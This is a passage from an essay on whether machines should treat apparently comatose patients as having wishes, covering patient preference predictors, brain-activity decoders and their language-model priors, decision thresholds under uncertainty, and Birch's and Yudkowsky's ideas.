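The personal version is still hypothetical. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, say they are working on a prototype but have not finished or formally tested it. *Patient preference predictors revisited* reports that no predictor of either kind has entered clinical use in the 18 years since the original proposal.

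The one partial test so far, *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025), used the answers of 1,811 Swiss participants in a survey on ageing. According to Earp and colleagues, its predictions were right up to 70.6 per cent of the time, about as often as relatives' are. Two of its developers, Georg Starke and Ralf Jox, had earlier called hopes for the personal predictor overly optimistic. Always guessing the most popular answer might be nearly as accurate as either the model or relatives.

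Earp and colleagues are more impressed by a study in which a language model used interviews with people to predict their attitudes and preferences with about 85 per cent accuracy. This appears to be the 2024 experiment that simulated about a thousand Americans. If so, the 85 per cent is relative to how consistently people repeated their own answers two weeks later, so the model predicted fewer than 85 per cent of their answers correctly, and the questions were not about ventilators.

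In *Personalized Patient Preference Predictors are Neither Technically Feasible nor Ethically Desirable*, Sharadin doubts that such a model would give one stable prediction, because small changes in a question's politeness or wording often change a language model's answer substantially. Earp and colleagues reply that people are sensitive to wording too, and that only experiments will show whether people or models are worse. That is fair, but relatives who waver usually look unsure, while a program can give opposite answers in equally confident prose.

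*P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* argues that the personal predictor adds little in either case, and warns that it can produce plausible answers that do not come from the patient's values. If a man once emailed his wife that he would never want a ventilator, she can read the email herself and doesn't need the predictor. The program will also produce an answer when nothing he wrote bears on ventilators, and that answer may not reflect his values. The predictor could still be useful when the evidence is spread across many small remarks and no relative has seen them all.

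The predictions also reflect other people's circumstances. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025) points out that Black and Hispanic patients in America are less likely than white patients to have do-not-resuscitate orders, partly because of historical mistrust of medicine. A model trained on such records might predict that a Black patient wants resuscitation because other Black patients distrusted their doctors, even if he trusts his.

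Even a perfect predictor of this kind estimates only a prior preference. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review which found that about 30 per cent of patients change their end-of-life preferences unpredictably. A model may therefore correctly estimate what a woman thought about a future illness but not what she thinks once she has it. Her nurses can't use it to find out whether her hip hurts this afternoon. Earp and colleagues accept that clinicians should still ask incapacitated patients about their present attitudes, as far as they can express them. Asking a patient who can't respond requires another method.

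### Reading present brain activity

Neural decoding is an attempt to infer from brain activity what a person is hearing, seeing or trying to say. McDonough describes a version that David Fischer is testing in Philadelphia. The patient hears words and sounds or sees pictures while a scanner or EEG records her brain activity. Machine-learning software looks for patterns that recur whenever she hears or sees a particular stimulus, then uses them to identify new stimuli from her brain activity alone. She doesn't have to follow instructions, so the method could help patients who no longer understand speech.

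Fischer hopes that a computer may one day turn unresponsive patients' thoughts into text or sound. At present the method identifies what someone has played or shown to a patient. Detecting that a patient is hearing her son's voice does not show whether she wants him to stay. There appear to be no published accuracy figures for decoding thoughts in unresponsive patients.

The published figures come from healthy people rather than unresponsive patients. In 2023 Jerry Tang, Alexander Huth and colleagues in Texas had three volunteers each listen to about 16 hours of stories in an fMRI scanner, so that software could learn how each brain responded to the meanings of words. For a new story, a language model generated candidate wordings, and the software predicted the brain activity each would cause and kept those that best fitted the scan. When a speaker said she did not have her driving licence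 yet, the software produced a sentence about a woman who had not started learning to drive. It got most of the exact words wrong but often captured the gist.

| Study | People | Result | What they had to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electrodes in speech areas (2024) | One man with ALS who could barely speak intelligibly | 97.5% of words right | Try to speak |
| Electrodes, silent speech (2025) | Four people with severe paralysis | Up to 74% accuracy | Imagine speaking |
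| fMRI, stories (2023) | Three healthy volunteers | Gist better than chance at 72–82% of moments | Listen attentively |
| Magnetic sensors outside the head (2025) | 35 healthy volunteers | 68% of characters right | Type sentences |
| EEG, same task (2025) | The same study's volunteers | 33% of characters right | Type sentences |

None of the people in the table had a disorder of consciousness, and the best results required surgery. EEG, the only method that intensive care units already use every day, performed worst.

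Everyone in these studies also cooperated. The Texas decoder failed when volunteers silently named animals or told themselves a different story, and a decoder trained on one person barely worked on another. Tang and Huth have since cut the training to about an hour by matching a new person's brain responses to those of earlier volunteers. The shorter training would suit a patient who tires quickly, but only if her injured brain still responds much as the volunteers' brains did.

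It is reassuring that people can defeat a decoder by thinking of something else, but this means that a patient who refuses to take part will look like one who is unaware, which was already a problem with the tennis scan. The protection is also incomplete. In the silent-speech study, researchers could detect traces of numbers when participants counted in their heads without being asked to say anything, and the team proposed that users unlock the decoder with an imagined password. Without such a safeguard, a decoder might present a passing thought, such as "I want to die" during a bad night, as a request the person may not have meant to make.

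### How fluent words can come from the language model

Many decoders combine brain activity with a language model, because the signal alone is too noisy to pick out words. In simplified form, they rank each possible sentence by multiplying two numbers:

score = (how well the sentence explains the signal) × (how likely the sentence was before the signal arrived)

The language model supplies the second number. This works very well for a man whose mind is intact and who can tell the researchers when the screen is wrong.

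Suppose a woman on a ventilator tries to say "turn the music off". Her signal is weak, and fits "music" only twice as well as "machine". The language model, which has been given her medical notes, rates "turn the machine off" as ten times more likely than "turn the music off". The odds are then 10 to 2 in favour of "machine". The screen shows a clear request to turn off her ventilator, with 83 per cent confidence.

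If her electrodes had come loose and recorded nothing useful, the odds would be the full 10 to 1, and the screen would show the same sentence with 91 per cent confidence.

In *Are EEG-to-Text Models Working?* (2024), Hyejeong Jo and colleagues tested models that were supposed to turn EEG into sentences and found that they scored about as well on random noise as on real recordings. Some earlier results were also inflated because the models received the correct preceding words at each step of the test.

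Rom Houben's typed messages came from his helper in much the same way, and both cases can be checked by asking for information that neither the helper nor the program could supply. Developers can also run the decoder on noise and on recordings from when the patient was asleep, and discard any sentence that appears there too. They can use a different language model and see whether the message stays the same. For a word that would change her treatment, it would be safer to give "music" and "machine" equal odds beforehand, so that the choice depends on the signal, even if the decoder then often prints nothing.

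The two routes are especially risky together. Earp and colleagues would build their predictor by training a language model on writing such as the patient's old emails, and it would be natural to train the decoder's language model on the same emails, since this should help it guess her vocabulary. If she once wrote that she would hate to live on a machine, the decoder would then be more likely to produce that sentence whenever her signal was weak. Her family would mistake this earlier wish for her present one and count it as a second, independent piece of evidence.

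### Three policies and one negative test

A designer could program a machine to assume that an unresponsive patient has no current wishes until he proves otherwise, for example by answering questions whose answers can be checked. The machine could instead assume that he has wishes once he passes a test of following commands. Or it could estimate how likely he is to have them and use that estimate in each decision.

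Take an invented patient, a man of fifty who had a stroke two months ago. He has shown no sign of awareness in five bedside examinations. He once told his sister that he would not want to live "like that" after visiting a friend in a nursing home. His doctors think there is a 30 per cent chance that he can follow commands. They give him one EEG test, with the illustrative error rates used earlier (it detects 38 per cent of people with the ability and wrongly flags 5 per cent of people without it), and it is negative. The chance that he can follow commands is now:

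(0.30 × 0.62) / (0.30 × 0.62 + 0.70 × 0.95) = 0.186 / 0.851 = 22 per cent

The chance that he is aware is higher, since he may be aware and no longer understand speech.

| Decision | No wishes until proven | Wishes after a positive test | Act on the probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explain each procedure to him | Not needed | Not needed | Yes |
| Local anaesthetic before a painful procedure | Not needed | Not needed | Yes |
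| Test him again | No particular reason | No particular reason | Yes |
| Strong, sedating painkillers all day | No | No | Only with some sign or likely source of pain |
| Stop the ventilator | Follow what he told his sister | Follow what he told his sister | The same, after more tests |

The first two policies would treat this man the same way, because they differ only when a test is positive. If his test had been positive, the chance that he could follow commands would have been about 77 per cent. The first policy would still treat him as having no wishes until he could answer questions, which many people who follow commands cannot do. The second would treat him as certainly having wishes, despite the remaining doubt. It would also do nothing for the many untested patients, so whether a patient was treated as having wishes would depend on whether his hospital owned the right software.

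If a precaution does an amount of good *b* when the patient is aware and an amount of harm *c* when he is not, it is worth taking whenever the chance that he is aware is above *c* / (*b* + *c*). Suppose that sparing an aware man the pain of a procedure does twenty times as much good as an unneeded anaesthetic does harm. The threshold is then 1 in 21, or about 5 per cent, and his chance of being aware is far above that. If strong painkillers all day would do only twice as much good if he is aware as harm if he is not, the threshold is 33 per cent.

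A second test is also worth doing. If its errors are unrelated to those of the first, it has about a 12 per cent chance of being positive. A positive result would raise the 22 per cent to about 68, and a negative one would lower it to about 15.

The weak point of this policy is its numbers, because the doctors guessed the 30 per cent and the weights were invented. A machine would repeat a bad guess at every bedside where it was installed, while a doctor's bad guess affects only the patients on one ward. So the thresholds should be public, and precautions that take little effort should not depend on a precise figure. For example, whether the chance is 15 or 30 per cent, staff should tell a man before they turn him over.

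The ventilator is different, because a 22 per cent chance that he is aware does not show which way he would decide. If he is aware, he may want the machine off or he may fear that someone will turn it off. His remark to his sister is still the best evidence of his wishes under all three policies. The chance that he is aware is a reason to examine him again before deciding, to set a date for the decision, and to make sure that he gets enough pain relief and sedation if treatment stops.

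### Birch's argument for precaution

In *The Edge of Sentience* (2024), the philosopher Jonathan Birch defends a policy close to the third policy above, but his does not require anyone to calculate a probability. The book is about beings that may or may not be sentient, meaning able to have experiences that feel good or bad.

He starts from a duty that people with very different moral views accept, to avoid causing gratuitous suffering. He argues that if the evidence leaves a realistic possibility that a being can suffer, it would be irresponsible to ignore it while waiting for scientists to agree on a theory of consciousness, which may take a very long time. People should therefore take precautions in proportion to the risk. Since judging what is proportionate involves values as well as facts, he would have panels of ordinary citizens decide, informed by experts.

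Birch concludes that doctors making an important decision should never assume that a patient with a prolonged disorder of consciousness feels nothing. They should consider the patient's interest in avoiding suffering and in being well, without treating this as a prediction of recovery. One negative EEG would not change this for the man with the stroke, because he might still feel something.

This is a good rule for pain. It protects patients whom every command test will miss, and it does not reward hospitals for failing to test. But nearly every patient short of brain death would qualify, so the rule does not help a hospital decide which ten of its hundred patients should get an hour of a specialist's time. Birch can answer that proportionality would settle this, but then the panels would make most of the decision, rather than the rule.

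Precautions can also harm the patient. Sedating drugs given in case a patient is in pain can hide the signs of awareness that doctors are looking for. In decisions about life support, it is hard to say which choice is cautious, because awareness can count for or against keeping the patient alive.

The argument is also limited to whether a patient can feel. A machine that accepted it would have a reason to prevent his pain but no reason to believe any particular claim about what he wants.

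### Being aware, wanting something, and a machine knowing what

The question of whether a machine should treat apparently comatose people as having wishes runs together three claims that need different evidence.

The claim that the patient is aware is the easiest to support. Repeated bedside examinations can support it, as can a followed command if the laboratory has shown that its procedure rarely gives a positive result when nobody is responding. A complex brain response to a magnetic pulse is weaker evidence, but it may be the only evidence available for someone who has lost language.

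A patient who is aware does not necessarily want anything. If she is drowsy, she may hear a voice without minding whether it continues. If she is in severe pain, though, she almost certainly wants it to stop, and doctors can know that without a decoder. Evidence for less obvious wishes would come from a pattern in her responses. Suppose she can choose between two pieces of music by making a tone go faster. If she keeps choosing the same piece on different days, when its position in the list changes and nobody in the room knows which one is playing, she prefers it.

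The claim that the machine can tell what a patient wants needs the most evidence. On the day it reports her wish, the machine has to answer checkable questions correctly, give opposite answers to opposite questions, and print nothing when someone replaces her signal with noise. These checks test how well the machine reads her signal, but they do not show that she understood what she was asking for.

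If there is a 22 per cent chance that a patient can follow commands, a 50 per cent chance that a patient who can do so has a settled wish about her ventilator, and an 80 per cent chance that the machine would read that wish correctly, the chance that all three hold is about 9 per cent (0.22 × 0.5 × 0.8). Even a machine that read wishes very accurately would usually be wrong to report one.

A machine can also answer the third question without any evidence on the first two. A preference predictor works equally well for a woman who is unconscious and for one who is listening. Its output may be a reasonable guide for her daughter, but the machine should label it as a prediction of what the woman would have said before the injury. If it speaks in the first person, with her voice and turns of phrase, people will forget that it is a prediction.

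A machine should treat an unresponsive patient as someone who may have wishes it doesn't know. It should keep looking for those wishes and not substitute its best guess. Yudkowsky wanted something similar from his much more powerful AI, which was supposed to leave a problem pending and call a programmer when a person's wishes were too uncertain to extrapolate. He also wanted it to be slow to accept a "yes" and to listen carefully for a "no".

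Acting on weak signals works well for choices such as a radio programme or a feeding schedule. If a patient's heart rate climbs each time a certain programme comes on, staff can change it without demanding proof. Acting on weak signals works badly for a ventilator, because a "no" could mean that the patient does not want the machine or does not want to die, and these call for opposite actions. A better guide for decisions about a ventilator is whether staff could undo the action.

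### Which mind to extrapolate from

Suppose the machine can read a patient's responses fairly well, and her doctors want to know what she would choose if she understood her situation. They could start from her mind as it is now or as it was before the injury.

Yudkowsky's extrapolation of a person's wishes has to climb "from the foothills of your current self", which is hard to apply to a badly injured patient. In his example, Fred learns one fact about a diamond and remains much the same man. But to work out what a woman with no lasting memory would want if she could weigh her prognosis over several weeks, we have to imagine her memory repaired, then perhaps her attention, and then her sense of time. With enough repairs, we are imagining the woman before the accident, and her present self no longer affects the answer.

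David Sobel raised a related worry about any imagined "ideal adviser", arguing that a perfected version of a person might judge the real one's limited life not worth living. Healthy people who imagine being paralysed tend to expect more misery than paralysed people report, and a restored and brilliant version of a patient with a brain injury might misjudge her life in the same way. A reader commenting on the Arbital page suggests limiting the improved self to knowledge and skills that the person could have gained with enough time, so that it would see her as misinformed rather than hopeless.

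For this woman, the limit would allow changes that could really happen to her. Her doctors could ask what she would want with her pain treated, fewer sedatives, a simple explanation repeated daily, and some months to adjust. They could actually make many of these changes and then ask her. They would not ask what she would want with an undamaged brain, because she won't have one.

One advantage of starting from the patient's earlier wishes is that there is far more evidence about them, from letters, friends and a lifetime of choices. She could also weigh matters then that she perhaps cannot now. When she is unconscious, those wishes are the only place to start. They are also the natural default when she may be aware but nobody can read her responses. However, they leave out everything she has learned since, including what her present life is like.

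It seems most defensible to start with the patient's present mind, as far as anyone can read it, then use her earlier values to interpret what she seems to want and fill in what she cannot communicate. If she chooses her daughter's voice over music day after day, and her old letters show that family mattered more to her than independence, her present choices and earlier values agree, and the doctors can go a little further in acting on her behalf. If they conflict, the machine should not choose between them. The wiki page *coherent extrapolated volition* quotes Yudkowsky as saying that where a person's extrapolated wishes could settle in several different places, the AI should keep the acceptable options open and not decide itself.

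That advice is easier to follow with some patients than with others. Keeping options open usually means continuing treatment, since death ends them all. Waiting does little harm to a woman who enjoys her daughter's visits, but for a woman in pain that drugs do not control, it prolongs what her earlier self refused.
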